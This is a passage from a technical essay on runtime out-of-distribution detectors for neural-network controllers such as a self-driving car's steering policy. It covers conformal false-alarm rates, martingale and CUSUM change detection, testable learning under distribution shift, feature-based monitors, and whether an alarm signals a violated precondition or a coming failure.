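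The argument doesn't depend on what the images look like or on how good the score is. A score that ignored the image and returned a random number would have the same false-alarm rate but detect nothing. The rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With α = 1% and a particular set of 999 images, the true rate is typically between 0.7% and 1.3%.

The count in step 4 has to include the new image. The formula in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) leaves it out, so an image that scores higher than the whole calibration set gets p = 0 and sets off the alarm however small α is. But one familiar image in n + 1 scores that high by chance.

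### 72,000 checks an hour

The guard makes 72,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 720 false alarms an hour, or 12 a minute. To get one false alarm in ten hours, the makers need a rate of 1 in 720,000. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images, so they need at least 719,999 images. With that many, the guard fires only when a new image scores higher than all of them.

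Ten hours of driving produce that many frames, but the frames are far from exchangeable. If the makers kept only one frame a minute to make them nearly independent, they would have to drive for 12,000 hours to collect as many.

### Why video frames break the guarantee

The order of frames in a video carries information because each frame nearly repeats the one before. Suppose that tunnels make up 1% of the training images and score higher than everything else. A 20-second drive through a tunnel, at 20 frames per second, then produces 400 consecutive p-values below 0.01, although every frame is familiar. Independent images would almost never do this. The long-run share of alarms may still be close to 1%, but any method that treats the 400 p-values as independent will greatly overstate the evidence that the inputs differ from the training data.

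One remedy is to calibrate on whole trips instead of frames. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, smooths the scores within each run, keeps only the highest, and sets the threshold so that a share α of normal runs exceeds it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) includes a similar threshold, computed from successful runs only. It also tries a separate threshold for each time step, computed from the scores at that step, but its guarantee for the whole run does not cover that version. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold that varies over the run and controls the share of successful runs flagged as failures.

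For the vehicle, 99 calibration trips would be enough for a false-alarm rate of 1% per trip. They are far easier to collect than 719,999 independent frames, but the threshold is then the highest score from any of the 99 trips, including scores caused by glare or odd road signs. A moderate change in conditions will not push the score above that threshold. The trips must also be exchangeable with later ones, and 99 summer trips are not exchangeable with a trip in December. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly hold in use because of changing surroundings, hardware wear and sensor drift.

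### Betting against the p-values

If all inputs are exchangeable, and each new score joins the pool against which the guard ranks later ones, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 (with ties broken at random). A long run of small ones is evidence of a change. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains the standard way to add up this evidence as gambling. A player starts with a capital of 1 and, at each frame, multiplies it by

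0.5 / √p.

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one close to 1 halves it. For evenly spread p-values the factor is 1 on average, so the game is fair. Mathematicians call the capital in a fair game a *martingale*, and a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the capital has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the game lasts. By contrast, a conventional test with a 1% error rate, repeated once a second, would raise about 36 false alarms an hour.

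Three p-values of 0.01 at the start of a trip raise the capital to 125 and trigger the alarm. Later in the trip, the same three values have almost no effect. In normal driving the average factor is 1, but the average of its logarithm is −0.19, so the capital nearly always shrinks towards zero. After an hour of normal driving, the player would need about 8,600 frames with p = 0.01, or about seven minutes of driving, to reach 100 again.

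Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay of such detectors can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They fix this by starting a new bet at every frame and combining all the bets, since a bet that starts when the conditions change has no losses from earlier frames.

The older CUSUM method ("cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954, achieves much the same by never letting the total fall below zero:

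C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + e_t)

Here e_t is the evidence from frame t, which is negative on average in normal driving and positive after a change. The guard raises an alarm when C_t reaches a threshold h. With e_t = ln(0.5/√p), the logarithm of the bet above, and h = ln 720,000 ≈ 13.5, nine frames with p = 0.01 trigger the alarm even after hours of normal driving.

This speed comes with a weaker guarantee about false alarms. A CUSUM detector will eventually raise one, so the makers can control only the average number of frames until it does, called the average run length. One false alarm in ten hours corresponds to an average run length of 720,000 frames. The same average could also result from frequent early alarms and a few very long runs. For their own detectors, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that the chance of a false alarm within the first m frames is at most m divided by the chosen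 run length, so here it is at most 10% in the first hour.

They also show how fast a detector can be. For a long average run length γ, the shortest achievable delay is about

ln γ / KL(P₁, P₀)

frames, where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions before and after the change and KL is the divergence from the previous section. Earlier conformal detectors could take a number of frames on the order of √γ. If P₀ and P₁ are normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the divergence is half the square of the shift in the mean. With γ = 720,000, this gives:

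| Shift in the mean | Frames | Time | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.3 s | 5 m |
| 1 | 27 | 1.3 s | 20 m |
| 0.5 | 108 | 5.4 s | 81 m |

The theorem assumes independent frames. Real video takes longer, because each frame adds little to the one before.

### Delays and false alarms in driving studies

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both ideas on a simulated car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle and whose camera took 20 images a second. They trained the network that estimated distance with rain settings from 0 to 20, then let the rain increase during the drive. They found that a martingale computed over video frames keeps growing even in familiar conditions, because the frames are correlated. One of their two detectors therefore used only the last 5 to 20 frames. The other generated several variations of each image, computed a p-value for each, and fed the resulting martingale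 values into CUSUM.

Across different settings, the detectors raised between 0 and 2 false alarms in 108 drives with familiar rain and missed none of the 92 drives with heavier rain. On average, they raised the alarm 12 to 21 frames (roughly 0.6 to 1 second) after the rain level passed 20. But the drives were short. If all 108 familiar drives lasted about 7 seconds, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail, they total less than 13 minutes, which is far too little to show that a detector raises only one false alarm in ten hours.

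In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) apply CUSUM to a vehicle's errors in predicting how other road users will move. This is closer to checking a postcondition, since the vehicle can measure a prediction's error only after they have moved. Errors are normally small on a motorway and large at a busy junction, so one threshold does not suit both. Their detector estimates which of two error levels currently applies and adjusts its threshold to match.

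The detector's average delay was 8.2 steps when it was given the distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 steps when it was not. The false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in both cases. Guo and Su define this rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, so there was about one false alarm every 29 steps. In a separate simulation where error levels tended to persist, false alarms were about 2,200 steps apart and the delay was 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for ordinary CUSUM. The imaginary vehicle takes 20 steps a second, so 2,200 steps last less than two minutes. The changes were also artificial, because Guo and Su altered recorded movements to make the predictions fail.

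Kang and Seo (2026) ran the most realistic test, in *CUSP*. They drove a wheeled robot off-road at five sites absent from its training data and recorded 142 events in which a person took over because of a hazard. Three annotators watched the video of each event and marked the moment when continuing became unsafe. Kang and Seo trained a network to predict that moment, standardised its output to a score z_t, and used CUSUM with e_t = z_t − 3. Under this rule, about 97% of normal frames contribute negative evidence, so a single spike fades while a modest but lasting rise accumulates.

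With thresholds set for ten false alarms an hour, CUSUM caught 85 of the 142 events, with a median delay of 3.7 seconds. A single-frame threshold on the same score caught 53. A conformal martingale with the same bet as above caught only 16, probably in part because its capital shrinks during normal driving.

This shows the value of accumulating evidence, but the false-alarm rate was 100 times the target of one in ten hours, and 40% of the events were missed. The score also measures danger rather than novelty, and Kang and Seo point out that unfamiliar terrain may be safe and familiar terrain may become unsafe. A conformal alarm signals only that evidence of a changed distribution has built up. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, treats the response to an alarm, such as retraining, as a separate design choice.

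### The cost of comparing whole distributions

All these detectors reduce each image to one number, or a few, and test whether those numbers have changed, so they can miss a change that doesn't affect them. Hallberg Szabadváry constructed an extreme case with pairs (x, y) that have mean (0, 0), standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ½. The score measures how far y is from its predicted value, x/2. When the mean moves to (20, 10), the new data are far from the old, but y is still x/2 on average. The p-values stay evenly spread, and no martingale built on them can detect the change. When the mean instead moved only to (2, 2), y was too high by 1 on average, and the martingale grew beyond 10²⁵⁵ within 10,000 examples.

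The change that the test missed left predictions of y from x as accurate as before, but it might matter a great deal to another component that uses x. Adding a second score, the distance from the centre of the data, reveals this change, but other changes may go undetected by both scores.

Testing for every difference between two distributions is impractical in high dimensions. Suppose an input consists of d yes-or-no features, and all 2^d combinations are equally likely in training but only an unknown half of them occur on the road. Samples from training and from the road look the same until combinations start to repeat, which takes about √(2^d) samples by the birthday paradox. For 100 features, that is about 10¹⁵ samples, which would take 1.8 million years to collect at 20 a second. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), existing tests that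 tolerate small differences between distributions over d real numbers also need samples and running time exponential in d.

### Testable learning with distribution shift

The makers don't need to know whether two distributions are equal. They need to know whether the policy still works, and this can be much easier to test. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, built a theory on this difference. Their algorithm receives labelled examples from a training distribution D and unlabelled inputs from a second distribution D′, about which they assume nothing. It then either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier h. For a chosen error ε and failure probability δ, it must have two properties:

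- soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, then h is wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs from D′
- completeness: if the inputs from D′ have the same distribution as those from D, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ

Neither property is worth much alone. An algorithm that always rejects is sound, and one that always accepts is complete.

Suppose each input is a single number, and the correct answer is "yes" above some unknown cut-off and "no" below it. If the training data are labelled "no" up to 0.49 and "yes" from 0.51, the cut-off must be between those two numbers. The algorithm counts how many of the new inputs also lie between them and accepts if hardly any do. Even if the new inputs were all near 5, where there was no training data, h would still be right, because we assumed that there is only one cut-off.

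For richer rules, Klivans and colleagues use a *moment-matching* test. A moment of degree k is the average of a product of k coordinates, such as the average of x₁x₂ for degree 2. The algorithm estimates all moments of D′ up to some degree and rejects if any differs noticeably from the corresponding moment of D. Otherwise it fits a polynomial p to the training labels (+1 and −1) and outputs the sign of p.

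The proof requires two polynomials of degree k that bound the true rule f from below and above at every input and are close to each other on average under D. Since p fits f well under D, it is also close to the lower polynomial under D. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to degree 2k. If those moments match between D and D′, then p is also close to the lower polynomial under D′, and the lower polynomial is close to the upper one. Since f lies between the two, p is close to f under D′, even though the algorithm uses no labels from D′.

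This test ignores differences that don't matter to the proof. For example, a coin that gives −1 or +1 and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 agree in their first three moments but not in their fourth, which is 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal distribution. A test up to degree 3 accepts one in place of the other. Checking only low-degree moments avoids the exponential computation needed to compare whole distributions, but it still takes a lot of computation. A small camera image of 57,600 numbers already has about 1.7 billion moments of degree 1 and 2.

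The method works for halfspaces (rules that answer "yes" on one side of a flat boundary), intersections of several halfspaces, and small decision trees, when the training inputs follow a suitable standard distribution, such as a Gaussian for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues prove that for some other classes, every method needs impractically many samples. One is the class of monotone functions, where switching a feature on never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". When ε and δ are at most 0.1 and d is large enough, any algorithm for this class needs at least 2^(0.04d) samples from D or from D′, which is about a trillion for d = 1,000. The same bound holds for convex sets. Ordinary learning without the test needs far fewer samples for both classes.

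Another limit applies when no single rule in the class is right on both distributions. Let λ be the smallest sum of a rule's errors on D and D′. No algorithm of this kind can guarantee an error much smaller than λ. The proof uses a D′ with the same inputs as D and all the labels reversed. An algorithm that has no labels from D′ can't distinguish it from D.

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) adds limits on what fast algorithms can do. The limits apply to algorithms that use only averages over the data, as many standard methods do. No fast algorithm of this kind can handle even one halfspace with an arbitrary offset unless the training data contain a reasonable share of both answers. Even with such data, none can handle an intersection of two such halfspaces.

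### Extensions to neural networks and single inputs

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory from yes-or-no outputs to numerical ones, such as the angle a steering policy outputs, and to rules that a neural network of fixed depth can express. The running time is polynomial in the input size and in 1/ε when the network has one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) neurons and the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition.

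For more general networks with k neurons in the first hidden layer and t layers of weights, the running time includes a factor of 2 raised to the power of roughly k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε. With k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, that exponent is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee also covers only the function that the paper's own algorithm, a form of polynomial regression, fits, so it doesn't certify a network already trained in the usual way.

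The algorithm accepts or rejects a whole batch, while a guard must decide about one image at a time. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show that the two tasks are closely related if the method has to work for every training distribution. An algorithm that rejects a batch of m inputs has found some difference between D and D′, so it must be possible to tell which distribution a single input came from slightly better than by chance, with an advantage of about 1/m. They combine many of these weak predictions to divide the input space into regions, and reject inputs from regions where inputs from D′ are common and inputs from D are rare. The resulting program checks inputs one at a time, but building it still requires a batch from D′.

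Because of the equivalence, known hardness results for judging single inputs also apply to the batch version. Even for halfspaces, no efficient method is likely to exist without assumptions about the training distribution. An efficient method for halfspaces exists if the learner can request the correct labels of inputs it chooses.

### Soundness as a contract

In Hoare's notation, soundness has the form

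the batch from D′ passes the test {use h} h errs on at most a share ε of inputs from D′

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a real contract, with a precondition that code can evaluate and a postcondition that someone has proved. A threshold on a familiarity score comes with no such proof. Completeness serves the purpose of Meyer's good-faith rule, since a caller whose inputs do come from the training distribution will almost certainly pass.

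The caller can run the test without the supplier. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) separates training from testing, so one party can train the classifier and another can check it against their own unlabelled data. Some of the paper's tests also accept a wide range of harmless changes. An operator could in principle collect images at a new site with a human driving, run the test overnight and then decide whether to use the policy there.

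No such test exists for the vehicle's policy, because the theorems assume conditions that it does not meet.

| The theorems assume | The vehicle has |
|---|---|
| independent inputs from one fixed D′ | correlated frames, changing conditions, and steering that affects the next image |
| a true rule from a simple class | a steering task that nobody can write down in pixels |
| training inputs from a mathematically convenient distribution | camera images whose distribution nobody knows |
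| a function fitted by a particular algorithm | a network trained in the usual way |
| one verdict for a whole batch | a decision to make every 0.05 seconds |

Even if all the other conditions held, a guarantee about the average over a batch would be weak for a vehicle. An error rate of 1% allows 720 bad steering commands among the 72,000 in an hour, and the guarantee would still hold if all 720 occurred within the same 36 seconds.

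## Whether an out-of-distribution alarm reports a violated precondition

Although no certified test exists for the vehicle's policy, its makers can still install a detector that raises an alarm when an image looks unfamiliar. Suppose it raises one at dusk. The argument that this alarm reports a violated precondition has three premises:

1. The evidence that the policy works covers only inputs like its training data.
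2. An alarm shows that an input is not like the training data.
3. The makers may make likeness to the training data a precondition of the contract.

So, the argument concludes, an alarm reports a violated precondition.

A violated precondition doesn't imply that the policy will fail. A 5.2 kg package violates the courier firm's condition even if the firm delivers it on time, and a dusk image could violate the vehicle's precondition while the policy steers well. Many people who install detectors want the stronger claim that an alarm predicts a failure, but that claim needs evidence about the policy's errors, which the argument doesn't include.

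The argument is also valid only if "like the training data" means the same thing throughout. For the evidence, it means that an input comes from the training distribution. For the alarm, it means that a score is at most some threshold. In the contract, the makers must state what it means. If they promise lane keeping in daylight on dry roads, with no other condition, an alarm at noon on a dry road does not report a violation. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, they cannot add another condition afterwards.

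### What the evidence covers

Suppose the makers test the policy on 10,000 independent images kept out of training, and it steers badly on 50. They can expect it to steer badly on about 0.5% of new images from the same distribution. The test doesn't show how the policy steers at dusk, because a policy that steers well at dusk and one that steers into a ditch could both have produced this result. The premise about the evidence is right to that extent.

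However, 0.5% is an average. If 0.4% of the training distribution has glare from a low sun and the policy fails on all of it, about 40 of the 50 bad results come from glare, and the overall figure is still 0.5%. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the policy handles every familiar input.

The premise can also be too narrow. A proof covers every input in the verified region, including inputs that the training drives would rarely produce, and test drives at dusk would add evidence about the policy's behavior at dusk. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks to give the same prediction under harmless changes, such as a shift of the whole image. The premise holds for the many policies whose makers have only average results on images from the training distribution.

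### Confidence, features and activations

Many detectors compute their score from numbers that the network already produces. The simplest raise an alarm when a classifier's highest confidence is low, but a classifier can be highly confident about inputs unlike its training data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, its confidence in some digit was between 0.95 and 1.

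One remedy is to divide all the network's outputs by a constant T, called the temperature, before computing the confidence. With two outputs of 6 and 0, the confidence is 0.998 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 3. With only two classes, changing T never changes which of two images has the higher confidence, so moving the threshold would have the same effect, but with more classes the order can change. In the digit example, T = 3 and a threshold of 0.6 filtered out a large part of the clothing while keeping the network's performance on digits. A policy that outputs only a steering angle has no confidence, so neither a confidence threshold nor a temperature can be applied to it.

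Detectors can also measure how far an input's features, the numbers in a late hidden layer, lie from those of the training inputs. Checking each number separately is not enough. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training images, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The values (2, −2) are unremarkable one at a time but very odd as a pair. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation ρ into account. For two such neurons with values a and b, its square is

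(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

which gives a distance of about 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). For a classifier, the usual score is the distance to the nearest class average.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes another monitor, which is built by running the training images through the finished network. For each correctly classified image, it stores a pattern of which ReLU neurons in a late layer are on. With four neurons, the pattern might be 0110, where 1 means on. The monitor compares a new image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class and raises an alarm if it differs from every one of them in more than a chosen number of positions. An alarm guarantees only that no correctly classified training image of that class produced a pattern that close.

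These scores disagree widely. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) built a tool that compares 19 monitors, and they report that typically none does well on every kind of OOD input. Some of their AUROC values for a network trained on handwritten digits are below, where GradNorm is a score based on the network's gradients.

| OOD images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | GradNorm |
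|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with added noise | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Digits with more contrast | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotated digits | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Japanese characters | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

GradNorm detects noise better than all the other monitors, but it scores nearly every inverted digit as more familiar than every ordinary one. Developers who don't know what kinds of unusual input their controller will encounter can't tell from such a table which score to use.

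### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues think better scores of this kind will not solve the problem. A confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which of its labels applies, and a feature score measures whether the input produces unusual features. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training a network only to tell its own classes apart does not require it to keep the information needed to determine this.

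In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks learned to distinguish them with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because the features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks don't separate cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 at telling dogs from the training classes, barely better than chance.

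The same could happen with a steering policy trained in dry daylight. The sheen of the road doesn't affect the right steering angle in those conditions, so training doesn't push the network to represent it. Sheen matters a great deal on ice, but a guard that reads only the late layers may detect nothing unusual, because the network can discard information that was irrelevant in training even if the task now depends on it.

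Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, have richer features. For four of them, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features of both familiar and OOD images. On the difficult OOD sets, even this classifier could not cleanly separate new examples of the two kinds. A curved boundary might do better than the classifier's flat one, so their claim that the remaining error is irreducible for any feature-based method is a little too strong. But a real detector has to place its boundary without any OOD examples, which makes detection harder. When they used the OOD set to pick the most useful directions among the features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

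Confidence scores can be low on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is rightly unsure about the label. Confidence scores distinguished these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network was also as confident on pictures of striped textures, which are OOD, as on ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, confidence-type scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average when thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images.

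These figures show how little a single alarm may prove. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 5% of familiar images and 40% of OOD images. If 1% of all images are OOD, then the share of alarms that are correct is

(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 7%

so 93% of the alarms are on familiar images. If half of all images are OOD, 89% of the alarms are correct. The premise that an alarm shows unlikeness is therefore nearly true on some roads and mostly false on others, with the same detector and the same threshold.

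Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies. Training the network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but it cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters. Methods that estimate uncertainty about the network's weights become less useful as training data accumulate, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Larger networks with more varied training help, and Li and colleagues recommend extensive pre-training to anyone who uses such scores. But even with the largest network they tried, the linear classifier's AUROC on a difficult set was below 0.95.

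### What theory allows a detector to learn

The earlier example with means 0 and 2 shows the main idea behind Fang and colleagues' theorem for overlapping distributions. The best threshold depended on how common OOD inputs were, although the training data stayed the same. A method that learns only from those data must produce the same guard however common OOD inputs are, so its guard can't be the best in every case.

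Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that must hold if detection is to be learnable. Let R_in be a guard's false-alarm rate on familiar inputs, R_out its rate of missed OOD inputs, and π the share of OOD inputs. For every π, the condition is

min [(1 − π) R_in + π R_out] = (1 − π) min R_in + π min R_out

where each minimum is over all the guards that the method can produce. A guard that never raises an alarm has R_in = 0, and one that always does has R_out = 0, so the right side is 0. With π = ½ the left side is about 0.16, because no guard does better than that on the two overlapping distributions. The condition fails.

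They also prove that, when inputs are bounded and only finitely many training distributions are possible, OOD detection is learnable exactly when, for each training distribution, a single guard can be nearly optimal both on familiar inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany that training distribution. Anyone who claims to have a general-purpose detector is in effect claiming that such a guard exists for the inputs the detector will meet.

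Garov and Chaudhuri respond that these results are more pessimistic than practice warrants. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the number of samples needed can be bounded in advance, from non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm eventually stops with a good guard but has no such bound. Several cases that are impossible to learn uniformly can be learned non-uniformly. For example, detection is non-uniformly learnable if the two distributions share no inputs and the training density is smooth. A smooth density can't drop suddenly to zero, so any point where it is high has a neighbourhood of known size that contains no OOD inputs.

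If the inputs also lie within a region of limited size, as camera pixel values do, the number of samples can be bounded in advance. The obvious way to get such a bound is to count the small neighbourhoods that cover the input space, but this count grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

The strongest defence of OOD detectors is that they may succeed in practice because real distributions and the usual test collections are well separated, as Garov and Chaudhuri suggest. Fang and colleagues agree that detection is learnable when OOD images differ clearly in both content and style. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, the pretrained similarity score was close to perfect on most pairs of datasets, which fits this view. Defenders can also point out that a monitor needs little compute and can run alongside a large network, whereas Azeem and colleagues describe formal verification as essentially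 infeasible for networks of practical size.

For the imaginary vehicle, this makes an alarm on a picture of the ceiling believable. Dusk is a harder case, because daylight fades into it gradually, with no gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Whether an alarm predicts failure

Even a detector that always identified an input's source correctly would be poor at detecting the network's errors. Guérin and colleagues call an input *out of model scope* if the network's answer to it is wrong, and they measured how well a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would find such inputs. They tested two network designs on three collections of small images, with nine OOD sets for each collection, which made 54 scenarios. Three of the nine sets had new classes, three had altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three had images that an attacker had modified. They could simulate the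 perfect detector because they knew which images were OOD.

In the scenarios with new classes, every alarm coincided with an error, because the network had no label for those classes. But in at least half of these scenarios, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. In the scenarios with altered or attacked images, it missed more of the errors, and many of its alarms were on images that the network classified correctly.

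The 7% depends heavily on the mixture of familiar and new images in the test. Suppose a network is right on 94% of 10,000 familiar images, and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes. The network makes 600 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. With only 100 images of new classes, it catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. A vehicle that mostly drives where its makers intended encounters a mixture closer to the second, so most of its network's errors may occur on images that no OOD detector should flag.

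Many OOD detectors can also detect model errors, as Dario and colleagues note, so OOD detection and error detection differ mainly in how testers grade the detectors. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the ranking by detected errors differed from the ranking by detected OOD images. Someone who relies on published OOD results may therefore choose a monitor that is worse at detecting errors.

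They also found an easy way to improve a monitor, which is to fit it only to training images that the network classifies correctly. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all the images treats those 127 as safe inputs. Leaving such images out raised the share of errors that a simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, averaged over the 54 scenarios, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed about the same.

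#### Alarms on familiar images

The 2018 activation-pattern monitor is an early example of a detector that finds some errors without finding OOD inputs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* tests it on new images from the same collections as the training images. All of its alarms were therefore false as reports of OOD inputs, but many were still useful. The table below gives the results for handwritten digits, where the network misclassified 1.19% of the images. The last column is calculated from the others.

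| Positions in which a pattern may differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

With the most tolerant setting, a flagged digit was about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one, but the monitor missed five out of six errors.

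On traffic signs, the monitor flagged 4.58% of the images. The network misclassified 54.54% of those, compared with 3.27% overall, but these percentages probably refer to different sets of images. At the strictest setting, the monitor flagged 32.92%, and the network misclassified 10.13% of those. If the 32.92% were a share of all the images, the flagged errors alone would make up 3.33% of them, more than the network's total of 3.27%. The monitor covered only the stop-sign class, so its percentages may be shares of the images that the network classified as stop signs.

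#### Detecting a drop in performance

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, detect distribution shifts from the robot's results and ignore its inputs. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. They count new conditions as OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in the training conditions.

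Their training method produces a policy together with an upper bound C on its expected cost in training conditions, which is valid with high probability. The robot then makes n runs in new conditions, with average cost c. If the new conditions were no worse than the old ones, the probability of an average this high would be at most

exp(−2n(c − C)²)

whenever c is above C. For a robot arm trained to pick up mugs, the bound was C = 0.1. If it fails 5 of 10 grasps, the formula gives about 0.04, which is below the usual limit of 0.05 and triggers an alarm. With 4 failures it gives about 0.17 and there is no alarm. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector needed four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm.

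They also tested a simulated drone that avoids obstacles using depth images. In one test, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the drone's average cost. One confidence-based detector flagged 100% of the sets of ten environments and another flagged 98.6%, while theirs flagged 0.1%. In a test with a real drone, their detector also detected a strong wind from a fan. No detector that uses only the depth image or the policy's output could have done so, because wind doesn't show in a depth image.

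In contract terms, this method checks the postcondition. Its alarms are therefore much better evidence of failure than an unfamiliarity score, but the robot has to fail several times before the method raises one. That is acceptable for a robot handling mugs, but not for a vehicle whose first failure may be a collision. The method can also need more failures than a short test provides. After ten flights through harder obstacle courses with the real drone, the evidence was still too weak for an alarm. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead of observed ones, which would give earlier warnings but make them depend on the quality of the predictions.

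Recent failure detectors for robot policies fall in between. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* set the threshold from successful runs, so an alarm means that a run looks unlike those successes. That is more closely tied to failure than being unlike the training data, though a robot can also succeed in an unusual way. Alarms from Kang and Seo's off-road detector are tied more closely still, because it was trained on moments that people judged unsafe. Alarms from such detectors can be good reasons to slow down, but they don't identify a condition that the caller should have met.

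### When the guard tests the assumption of a proof

If the contract promises good steering whenever s(x) ≤ 3.2, an alarm means by definition that the precondition was violated, as with the published function `familiar`. But that promise lacks support, because tests on held-out images measure only the policy's average performance on training-like images that score at most 3.2, not its performance on a dog that scores like a cat or an icy road that scores like a dry one.

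A proof can supply the missing support. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, describe how to connect one to a guard:

1. Run all the training images through the finished network and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a late layer. These ranges form an envelope around the training data.
2. Prove that the remaining layers give an acceptable output for every combination of values inside the envelope.
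3. On the road, check whether the values for each new image lie inside the envelope, and raise an alarm if any of them doesn't.

The proof has to deal only with the last few layers, so it avoids both the size of the full network and the problem of describing valid images in pixels. Write h(x) for the values in the late layer and B for the envelope. Then the result is a Hoare triple:

h(x) ∈ B {run the remaining layers} the output is acceptable

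The argument is strongest here because the guard accepts exactly the inputs that the proof assumes. An alarm therefore reports a violated precondition by definition, and the absence of an alarm guarantees the postcondition. The assumption doesn't involve a probability distribution. The training data determine the size of the envelope of accepted values, but the completed proof holds for any image whose values fall inside it, including one taken at dusk.

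#### How tight the envelope is

The envelope has to be small enough for the proof to succeed. Suppose the late layer has two neurons with values a and b, both between 0 and 1 on the training images, and the steering angle is 10a − 10b degrees, with negative angles to the left. The makers want to prove that the policy never steers more than 5° to the left. An envelope with only these ranges contains the point a = 0, b = 1, where the angle is −10°, so the proof fails. But if a − b was never below −0.1 on the training images, none of them came near that point, and the makers can add this limit to the envelope. The angle then can't go below −1°, so the proof succeeds.

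Cheng and colleagues met this problem with an Audi network that uses a camera image to compute the next point a car should drive to. Ranges for single neurons were often too loose, so the team sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* describes another refinement, which groups the training data into clusters and draws a separate box around each to exclude the empty space between them.

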